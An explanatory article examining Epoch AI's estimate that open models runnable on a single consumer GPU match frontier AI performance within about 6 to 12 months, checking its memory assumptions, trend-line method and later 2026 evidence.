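# Epoch AI's finding that frontier AI performance reaches consumer GPUs within about a year

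## What did Epoch AI find, and why can small models catch up so quickly?

On 15 August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in artificial intelligence, published an estimate of how long the abilities of the best AI models take to reach home computers. They found that a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, can run language models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average delay ranged from 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on which of the four measures they used.

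A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Other developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Here, a frontier model is one that had the world's best score on a given measure when it was released.

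Whether an open-weight model runs well at home depends mostly on memory. A graphics card, or GPU, runs a model quickly only if the whole model fits in the card's own memory, which is 24 GB on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 32 GB on the RTX 5090. At the common 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At about 4 bits, the same model takes up roughly 17 GB, with some loss of precision. The model also needs room for its KV cache, a working memory that grows with the length of the text. A home-runnable model is an open-weight model that fits on one such card. The home lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a home-runnable model matching it.

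The any-size lag is the same delay measured for the best open-weight model of any size, including models that need a server. Epoch estimated this lag first. In November 2024, TIME reported that Epoch researchers led by Ben Cottier had analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and estimated that the best open ones lagged by about a year. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. The lags ranged from 5 to 22 months, and Somala and Emberson say their own result is consistent with that range.

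That consistency proves little. Every model that can run at home is also an open-weight model, so on the same test at the same date, the best open model of any size cannot lag further behind the frontier than the best small one. If small models appear to trail by 6 to 12 months and open models of any size by about 12, the two studies must differ in their tests, methods or years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of about three and four months for open models of any size.

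### The four measures

| Measure | What it tests | Average home lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard to answer by searching the web | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, in subjects from law to engineering | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis | 6.3 months |
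| LM Arena Elo | Votes by users who compare the answers of two unnamed models | 12.4 months |

The four measures are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Unlike the other three, LM Arena relies on users' votes. It turns them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. LM Arena shows the longest lag, slightly more than the "within a year" in Epoch's title, probably because users ask about anything, while a developer can train a model for a known style of exam. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, so the real-world lag may be somewhat longer.

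The gap between small models and the frontier can look quite different when measured in months than when measured in points. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from LG AI Research that can run at home, scored 74 on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. That was within a point of the 75 that OpenAI's o1 had scored a little over seven months earlier, in December 2024. But xAI's Grok 4, also released in July 2025, scored 87, which put EXAONE 13 points behind.

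The two units can also move apart. When o1 came out, Epoch AI found it 20 percentage points ahead of the best downloadable model on GPQA-Diamond, which was Microsoft's small Phi-4. That sounds like a long way. Yet Phi-4's score in the home-GPU data, 57.5, was one that OpenAI's o1-mini had first passed only three months earlier. The frontier had just jumped, and a jump widens the gap in points at once, while the gap in months grows only if the followers are slow to respond. (Epoch's averages come from trend lines and not from such pairs.)

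### Why the gap is short

Epoch attributes the short lag to open-weight developers scaling up their models at a pace comparable to closed developers, distillation working well, and newer consumer GPUs holding larger models. It does not say how much each cause contributes, but the scores it published with the finding allow a rough estimate for some of them.

Memory is the easiest factor to check. Epoch estimates that moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised the largest model that fits from about 28 to about 40 billion parameters. Without the larger card, the best score from a model that runs at home in early August 2025 would have been 68.9 instead of 74 on GPQA-Diamond, 77 instead of 82 on MMLU-Pro, and 49 instead of 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. So the extra memory added four or five points. The best small models had gained far more than that on GPQA-Diamond since June 2024,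 when Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36. Most of the catching up must therefore have come from models that do more with each parameter.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues tried to measure this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to reach the same score, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open-weight base models (models before any tuning for conversation) and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The first Llama, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3.

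At that pace, density grows almost fivefold in 7.4 months, so a 40-billion-parameter model could then match an earlier one with about 190 billion. Xiao and colleagues caution that the rate varies with the choice of benchmarks and that test questions may have leaked into training data. The rate may understate how fast a small model can catch up with a very large one. Epoch's table lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times the size of Gemma 2 27B. If the number of parameters needed halved every 3.3 months, closing that gap would take 20 months, but Gemma passed GPT-4's LM Arena rating after 12. One reason could be that developers rarely train their largest models to the limit of what the parameters can hold. Xiao and colleagues make this point about Llama 3.1 405B, which was among the strongest open models of its time but not the densest.

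What raises density? Xiao and colleagues credit mainly more and better training data, and a standard formula they use shows why data can stand in for size:

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The card fixes N, and therefore the first term. A developer can still shrink the second term by training on more tokens, but each additional token helps less, and the error can't fall below the first term.

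In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla model popularized a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed training budget. That ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, and developers of small models abandoned it long ago. In Epoch AI's data on models of 32 to 40 billion parameters, the ratio rose from 25 for Falcon-40B in March 2023 to 91 for Yi-34B that November and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024. The Qwen model has less than half of Chinchilla's parameters but used six times as much training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training.

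Epoch estimates that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 across open-weight models in general. Many large models are now sparse, using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. Because a GPU has to hold all the parameters, the trend overstates the growth in training data per gigabyte of memory. The growth in data has been measured, and it plausibly helps explain the short lag between frontier models and those that run on consumer GPUs, but nobody has isolated its contribution.

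Epoch's first cause, the comparable pace of scaling, seems to explain less for small models than for large ones. EXAONE 4.0 32B took about 2.7 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, somewhat fewer than the 3.5 × 10^24 of Qwen2.5-32B ten months earlier, and still scored 27 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. These are only two models, from different developers, and the figures leave out later training stages. But a gain of that size must have come from something other than more pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho finds that even for open-weight models of all sizes, the gap in training compute to the frontier has grown, though not dramatically, while the lag in capability has stayed roughly constant.

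Much of the gain probably came from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced the method in September 2024, and other developers copied it within months. Distillation, which now usually means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, then spread it further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its large reasoning model R1 together with smaller models distilled from it. One of them started from Qwen2.5-32B, which allows something close to a before-and-after comparison. Qwen's own chat version had scored 47 on GPQA-Diamond and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index. The distilled version, with the same number of parameters, scored 62 and 41. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, which Ho estimates at about 4 billion tokens, compared with 18 trillion in Qwen's original training.

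Distillation cannot account for all of those 15 points, because Qwen's own reasoning preview of the same size had already reached 56 in November 2024, before R1 existed. Distillation also lets a large open-weight model help small ones. DeepSeek scaled up a model that needs a server, and its outputs improved models that can run without one.

The limits of distillation are less clear. Ho calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation cuts compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on narrow ones. He would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, and its distilled versions scored lower as they got smaller: 62.1% at 32 billion parameters, 49.1% at 7 billion and 33.8% at 1.5 billion. Xiao and colleagues had earlier found that most of the distilled or pruned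 models they examined (pruning deletes the less useful parts of a network) were less dense than the models they came from. They suspect that developers had trained the smaller models too little. Their sample predates the reasoning models, so it does not contradict the R1 result, but it is evidence against distillation being a reliable way to pack more capability into each parameter.

Prices offer an outside check on this progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But competition and better chips also lower prices, and a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to run if it uses many more of them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. They found that the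 cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. When they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can sell access to, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly drop to better algorithms.

A factor of three per year is well below the twelvefold yearly gain implied by a doubling every 3.3 months. The periods and models differ, but answer length probably explains part of the gap, because a small reasoning model has fewer parameters but writes longer answers, which offsets some of the saving. This often suits home users, since memory is their hard limit and a longer answer mainly takes more time, plus some extra KV cache. The price decline is best read as partly a result of capability moving into smaller models, not as another reason they catch up.

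Factual knowledge does not seem to shrink in this way. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and compared 100 open-weight models by release date. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones. The monthly gain was 0.0013, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the density trend predicted 0.0129. A model can work out the answer to a physics problem, but it has to store facts such as the year a provincial museum opened, and earlier experiments put its capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li regards the result as falsifying the density trend. It seems narrower than that, since four of the five benchmarks behind the trend test logic, mathematics or programming, and both findings can be true. The R1 experiment is consistent with this, since the distillation that added 15 points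 on GPQA-Diamond added only 4 on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on recall. A model that runs on a home computer may well match last year's frontier model on GPQA-Diamond and still answer far fewer questions about obscure facts.

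## How was the lag calculated?

The calculation starts from memory. Epoch AI counted a model as home-runnable only if all of it fits on the card with its parameters stored at 4 bits, and divided the memory it needs into three parts:

memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

The weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter, a little more than the half byte that 4 bits would suggest. Epoch put the KV cache at 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, with one byte for each stored number, and allowed 2 GiB of overhead for the software. (A gibibyte, or GiB, is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte.)

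Epoch converts the RTX 4090's 24 GB to about 22.4 GiB. Cache and overhead use 8.6 GiB, leaving 13.8 GiB for weights, which can hold about 27 billion parameters. The RTX 5090's 32 GB convert to 29.8 GiB, leaving 21.2 GiB for weights after the same deduction. That is enough for about 42 billion parameters, though Epoch gives the ceiling as about 40 billion.

Epoch applied cutoffs of 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090's era and 40 billion in the RTX 5090's. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090* gave 30 January 2025 as the newer card's expected launch date. The rounding of these cutoffs hardly matters, because the largest model in Epoch's data under the first cutoff has 27 billion parameters and the largest under the second has 33 billion.

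### Is the KV cache really that large?

The cache figure matters much more. When a language model generates text, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer of the network caches two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, so it doesn't have to recompute them.

Eight thousand tokens is short for a reasoning model. Epoch notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which it estimates would need a 15 GiB cache. At that length, Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32.8-billion-parameter model, would need 16.5 GiB for weights, 15 GiB for cache and 2 GiB for overhead, for a total of 33.5 GiB. That is more memory than an RTX 5090 has, and the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters. If that were right, the best small models in Epoch's data could not run on that card at the answer lengths reasoning models often need.

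The problem mostly disappears when the cache is worked out from the design of an actual model. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, gives the formula:

cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that compare tokens side by side, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. In the original design every head has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and in each layer 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists its head dimension as 128. At one byte per number, that makes

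2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 131,072 bytes per token,

or 1 GiB at 8,192 tokens and 2.4 GiB at 20,000. Both are roughly a sixth of Epoch's figures.

Epoch says only that its 6.6 GiB cache estimate assumes the depth and width of a "Llama-class" model. If each of the 64 heads in Qwen3-32B had its own keys and values, the cache at 8,192 tokens would be 8 GiB, so Epoch probably didn't account for heads sharing them. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports that ignoring this sharing overstates the cache size eightfold for Llama-3-70B.

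| Case | Weights (GiB) | KV cache (GiB) | Overhead (GiB) | Total (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, Epoch's cache at 8,000 tokens | 13.6 | 6.6 | 2 | 22.2 |
| 40 billion parameters, Epoch's cache at 8,000 tokens | 20.1 | 6.6 | 2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Epoch's cache at 20,000 tokens | 16.5 | 15 | 2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, recomputed cache at 8,192 tokens | 16.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, recomputed cache at 20,000 tokens | 16.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 20.9 |
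| Qwen3-32B, recomputed cache at 32,768 tokens | 16.5 | 4.0 | 2 | 22.5 |

The last row is the realistic one for hard questions because Qwen, the model's developer, recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most queries. That fits easily on an RTX 5090. Newer designs need even less cache. In Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, only one layer in four keeps a cache that grows with the text. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that this cache takes 32,768 bytes per token, or 0.25 GiB at 8,192 tokens.

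On these numbers, Qwen3-32B also fits on the older RTX 4090 at 20,000 tokens, so the 28-billion-parameter cutoff was probably too strict. It excluded Qwen2.5-32B, whose cache takes the same space per token as Qwen3-32B's. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024, while the best model under the cutoff, Mistral Small 2, scored 38. But counting 32-billion-parameter models from the start shortens the average lag on GPQA-Diamond only slightly, from 7.4 months to about 7.1.

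It makes more difference to how much of the improvement can be credited to the newer card. Under Epoch's cutoffs, the RTX 5090's extra memory added four or five points by August 2025. But the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B needs only about 18 GiB, so it would also have fit on the RTX 4090. It scored 71 on GPQA-Diamond, 81 on MMLU-Pro and 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. The RTX 5090 can then account for at most three points on GPQA-Diamond, one on MMLU-Pro and none on the index.

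### The other memory assumptions

Epoch also seems to understate how much memory the cards have. It treats their advertised sizes as decimal gigabytes, but a card sold as 32 GB has close to 32 GiB. In *How to understand OOM and foresee memory usage*, a support thread for the serving program vLLM ("OOM" means out of memory), a user posted a log showing 31.36 GiB on an RTX 5090. An RTX 4090 shows about 23.65 GiB. The conversion therefore understates each card's memory by more than 1 GiB, enough for another 2.5 to 3 billion parameters.

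The other two terms look less favorable in the same log. The user was trying to run a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, which took 18.47 GiB to load, or about 0.73 bytes per parameter, including a small add-on that drafts tokens ahead to save time. The program then ran out of memory while setting up the cache, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens. By the figures in *Minima-KV*, a text of that length needs only 0.5 GiB for the part of the cache that grows with length, so most of the shortage must have come from the way the program reserves memory.

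The failed set-up came from one user and had several optional features switched on, so it doesn't establish how much memory these models need. Still, 0.54 bytes per parameter and 2 GiB of overhead are figures for an installation that uses little memory. At 0.73 bytes per parameter, Qwen3-32B with 20,000 tokens would need about 27 GiB, which still fits on an RTX 5090 but not on an RTX 4090. Epoch's inclusion of 32-billion-parameter models therefore seems safe for the 5090, but whether they fit on the 4090 depends on how much the user compresses the weights.

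Epoch says that requiring all the weights to fit on the GPU biases its selection against sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparse models do better than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters, but worse than ordinary models with the same total. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses 22 billion parameters per token, but storing all 235 billion would take about 118 GiB at 4 bits.

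A home user can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which makes it slower, or compress the weights below 4 bits, which lowers its quality. Epoch expects that using these methods would reduce the lag modestly. The slowdown should be smaller for sparse models, since the computer reads fewer weights for each token.

### Choosing the models and their scores

Epoch's own benchmark data focuses on models near the frontier and includes few small ones. To find the strongest small models, Epoch searched the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that ended in February 2025. It used data from Artificial Analysis to check the leaderboard and cover later months.

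Epoch AI preferred scores from Artificial Analysis, then from its own Benchmarking Hub, then from developers' reports, which tend to give slightly higher scores. One score, for Mistral Small 3 on MMLU-Pro, came from a chart in the developer's announcement. The LM Arena ratings are "style-controlled", meaning they adjust for how an answer's length and formatting influence voters.

On GPQA-Diamond, most of the small models' scores come from Artificial Analysis, while all of the frontier scores come from Epoch's hub. If one tester's method gave scores one point higher across the board, the average lag would change by about 0.4 months. A difference of two or three points would matter, but it would not change the seven-month lag to two months or fourteen. On MMLU-Pro and the composite index, the frontier scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so the comparison is cleaner.

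Some potentially important open models are missing because Epoch found no score for them. A missing model can only make the best small models look weaker than they were, so if these gaps affect the estimated lag, they lengthen it. The gaps are largest on LM Arena, where the data has no rating for EXAONE 4.0 32B, the best small model on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, or for the distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1.

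The size limit assumes that each model's weights are stored at 4 bits, but Epoch doesn't describe adjusting the scores for the resulting loss of precision.

### From scores to months

Epoch next took the record-setters in each group, meaning the models that beat every earlier model in the group, and fitted a straight line to their scores by release date. If the line for frontier models is a_F + b_F·t and the line for home-runnable models is a_H + b_H·t, where t is time, then the lag at a score s is the horizontal distance between them:

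lag(s) = (s − a_H)/b_H − (s − a_F)/b_F

Epoch reports the average of this distance. Refitting the lines to the record-setting models in its published GPQA-Diamond data and averaging over the scores that both groups reached (31 to 74) gives 7.4 months, the same as Epoch's figure. The small models gained about 35 points a year and the frontier models about 28, so the fitted lag falls from 9 months at a score of 31 to a little under 6 months at 74.

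Part of that may come from the test's 100% limit, which forces the leading models' trend line to flatten first. Epoch says a logistic curve, which levels off near the limit, would suit such scores better but gives very similar results.

Epoch used bootstrapping to estimate how much the slopes of its fitted lines depend on which models happen to be in the data. It drew 500 random samples of the data with replacement, refitted the line to each, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes as a 90% interval. It published no interval for the average lags. The "6 to 12 months" in its finding is the spread between four tests, not a margin of error. The three shorter lags are not separate confirmations, because their measures overlap.

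A simpler way to check the lag is to take the latest home-runnable model to set a record on each measure and find the first frontier model that scored at least as high.

| Measure | Latest home-runnable record | First frontier model at or above it | Lag by this rule | Epoch's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74 (15 July 2025) | o1, 75 (5 December 2024) | 7.3 months | 7.4 months |
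| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82 (15 July 2025) | o1, 84 (5 December 2024) | 7.3 months | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 53 (29 July 2025) | o3-mini (high), 55 (30 January 2025) | 5.9 months | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 1,382 (29 July 2025) | o1, 1,398 (5 December 2024) | 7.8 months | 12.4 months |

The close agreement on the first three measures is partly luck. If EXAONE had scored 76 on GPQA-Diamond, it would have been matched with o3-mini, and the lag would have been 5.5 months. Lags for earlier record-setters on the same test range from 10.4 months, for Mistral Small 2 in September 2024, to 2.2 months, for s1.1-32B in February 2025. The lag for s1.1-32B is so short because no frontier model had scored between 62 and 75 until o1 came out, two months before s1.1-32B reached 63.6. Fitted lines smooth out these jumps, which is a good reason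 to prefer them for estimating an average lag.

The rule also slightly favors the small models. In every row, the home-runnable model scores a point or two below the frontier model it is counted as matching, or 16 points below on LM Arena's scale. By early August 2025, when the data end, no home-runnable model had equalled o1 on any of the three measures for which the table includes o1.

### Why LM Arena stands apart

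On LM Arena, the simple rule gives a lag of 7.8 months, while the fitted average is 12.4 months. The difference comes mainly from how fast the two groups of models improved. Epoch found that home-runnable models gained 125 rating points a year, while frontier models gained only 80. At those rates, home-runnable models take 9.6 months to gain 100 points and frontier models take 15, so the lag shrinks by more than five months for every 100 points. The average over the whole period is therefore longer than the lag at the end.

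Individual models show the same pattern. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 led models that can run at home for 16 months, until QwQ-32B passed its rating. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, led for 10 months, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 9.

The rate at which the lag has been shrinking is less certain. Fitting a line to all 19 frontier models with a rating in Epoch's table, including those that set no record, gives Epoch's slope of 80 points a year. The record-setters alone gained about 91 points a year. With that slope, the lag falls from 13 months at a rating of 1,275 to 9 months at 1,382, the range that both frontier and consumer-GPU models reached, and averages 11 months. Epoch's average of 12.4 months may also include lower ratings, where the frontier line has to be extrapolated.

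Based on the LM Arena data, 8 or 9 months is a better estimate than 12 of how far home computers lagged behind the frontier in August 2025. Projecting the shrinking lag forward would be a mistake, because the trend lines for record-setting models would cross in mid-2027 and small models would then be ahead of the frontier. That is impossible, since a model with the best score would itself be a frontier model, even if it could run on a home computer.

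## Does the estimate hold outside those benchmarks, and in 2026?

Epoch AI warns that small open models may be optimized for particular benchmarks. This matters for at least three of its four measures: GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, whose questions anyone can download, and the Artificial Analysis index, which included both benchmarks.

A model can become optimized for a benchmark without its developer cheating. Test questions spread across the web and end up in training data. Developers also train on large numbers of similar questions, or release whichever version of a model scores best. All of this can raise a model's score more than its ability. A private benchmark, whose owner keeps the questions secret, is harder to optimize for. If developers of open models optimize for benchmarks more than closed developers do, their models should trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public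 ones.

An informal 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks found this pattern for open models of any size. It set a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, the recent lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

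The lag measured on private benchmarks is probably somewhat too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and faults at those companies can lower the scores. Some of the private tests were also partly exposed to developers of closed models, which would raise those models' scores. The private and public benchmarks also differ in subject, and all three reasoning benchmarks, the category with the longest lag, are private. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain all of the difference of about four months.

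Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for models that run on consumer GPUs. If private tests added four months to Epoch's 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, their lag would be a little over 11 months. If private tests nearly doubled the lag, as they did for open models in general, it would be about 13 months. Both figures are guesses, but they show how the lag could approach or exceed a year.

### Where small models match and where they don't

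Direct evidence on small models is mixed. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the firm's Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low. Both models fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits.

Despite their equal totals, the models differ widely on some tests. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, both versions of GPT-5 scored −10, while Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. Size matters here, since the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. Artificial Analysis says small models can't close this gap by reasoning for longer.

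Results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, are similar. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a score of 20% for that model, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter open model. Google's open model of 2 April 2026, evidently Gemma 4 31B, scored 10%. An older and much larger open model from Alibaba, whose release date matches the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 of July 2025, scored 40%, although its overall rating was a point lower than that of the other two. This fits Li's finding that newer models recall obscure facts no better than older models of the same size.

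Small models do better as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of the tasks in TerminalBench Hard, which tests work on a computer's command line, and GPT-5 at low completed 27%. So the simple story, in which small models do well on exams and badly at practical work, is wrong for at least some practical work. (Developers can train for agent benchmarks too, and by 2026 they had good reason to.)

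Results on very long tasks look less favorable. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and Epoch lists a result of $463 for Qwen 3.5 Flash against a best result of $16,843. The best result may belong to a much newer model, so we can't infer from the dollar gap how many months behind the small model is.

Epoch has also tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six leading models each got 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research reports, with about as much context as a new employee would have. No model met Epoch's standards reliably. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. The trial was small and was not designed to test models that run at home, but if leading open models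 struggled, much smaller ones would be unlikely to do better.

A small model can also take a long time to match a score. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while Gemma 4 31B needed 39 million. The extra tokens mean a longer wait for a home user.

### Newer estimates for open models of any size

Since October 2025, Epoch has published several new estimates of the any-size lag, and others have made their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used a general index from Artificial Analysis.

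| Date | Source | Measure | Open-weight models | Any-size lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best available, on average | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best since January 2026, such as Kimi K2.6 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months |
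| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity version of its index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The shortest lags come from general indexes, and the longer ones come from cybersecurity and an unusual visual test. Benchmark optimization would produce roughly this pattern, but so might differences in the abilities tested.

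The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reports that in early 2026 open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 ECI points and by four months. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months rather than four. The frontier rose quickly around the turn of the year, which may explain part of the difference. The four-month figure probably makes open models look closer to the frontier than the 8-point figure does.

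AISI found that open models were further behind closed ones on a long task than on narrow ones. Its 70 narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering a program. On these, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran models in a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. In the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

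AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, the results also don't show whether it lacks a particular hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shortened on its tests. On Epoch's general index, the lag has lengthened slightly. Epoch's later cyber estimate is close to the top of AISI's range. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

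Raschka's 93-day lag is the sum of two periods. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score that Kimi matched. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measured this way, a lag grows by one day every day and falls only when a better open model arrives. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

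None of these estimates updates the home lag, because the models are far too large for a consumer GPU. Moonshot AI said that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. At Epoch's 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need about 1,500 GB, the combined memory of 47 RTX 5090 cards. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would need 13 cards.

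If the best open model of any size trails the frontier by six months on cyber tasks, as estimated, then open models that run on a consumer GPU must trail by at least that much. Nobody has reported how much longer their lag is. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open models includes no repeat of the consumer-GPU study.

### Checking the home lag with 2026 models

The simpler rule, which looks for the first frontier model to reach a small model's score, can give a rough update. The scores have to come from one version of one index, because Artificial Analysis makes its Intelligence Index harder from time to time, which can sharply lower a model's score. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026, the month it was released (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), but it scores 20 on version 5.0.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8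 27B*).

| Index | Small model | Earliest frontier match with a known score | Home lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, May 2026 | Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B), 145 (25 February 2026) | o3, 147 (16 April 2025) | 10.3 months |
| Intelligence Index, April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B, 42 (late February 2026) | GPT-5 at medium, 42 (7 August 2025) | At least 6.5 months |
| Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | Qwen3.8 27B, 52 (August 2026) | GPT-5.5, 55 (23 April 2026) | At least 3 to 4 months |
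| Progress Index, December 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini, 300 (20 November 2026) | Claude Fable 5, at least 323 (9 June 2026) | At least 5.4 months |

The first row is the most useful, because Epoch's table also covers the older frontier models, but it has two weaknesses. First, Epoch classes the hosted model as closed, although *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* confirms that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is open. The difference is probably small, since an open Alibaba model released a day earlier and Google's open model of 2 April have the same rounded ECI score. Second, Epoch's uncertainty interval for the small model runs from 141 to 151, so its match could be anything from o1 in December 2024 to a model from late 2025.

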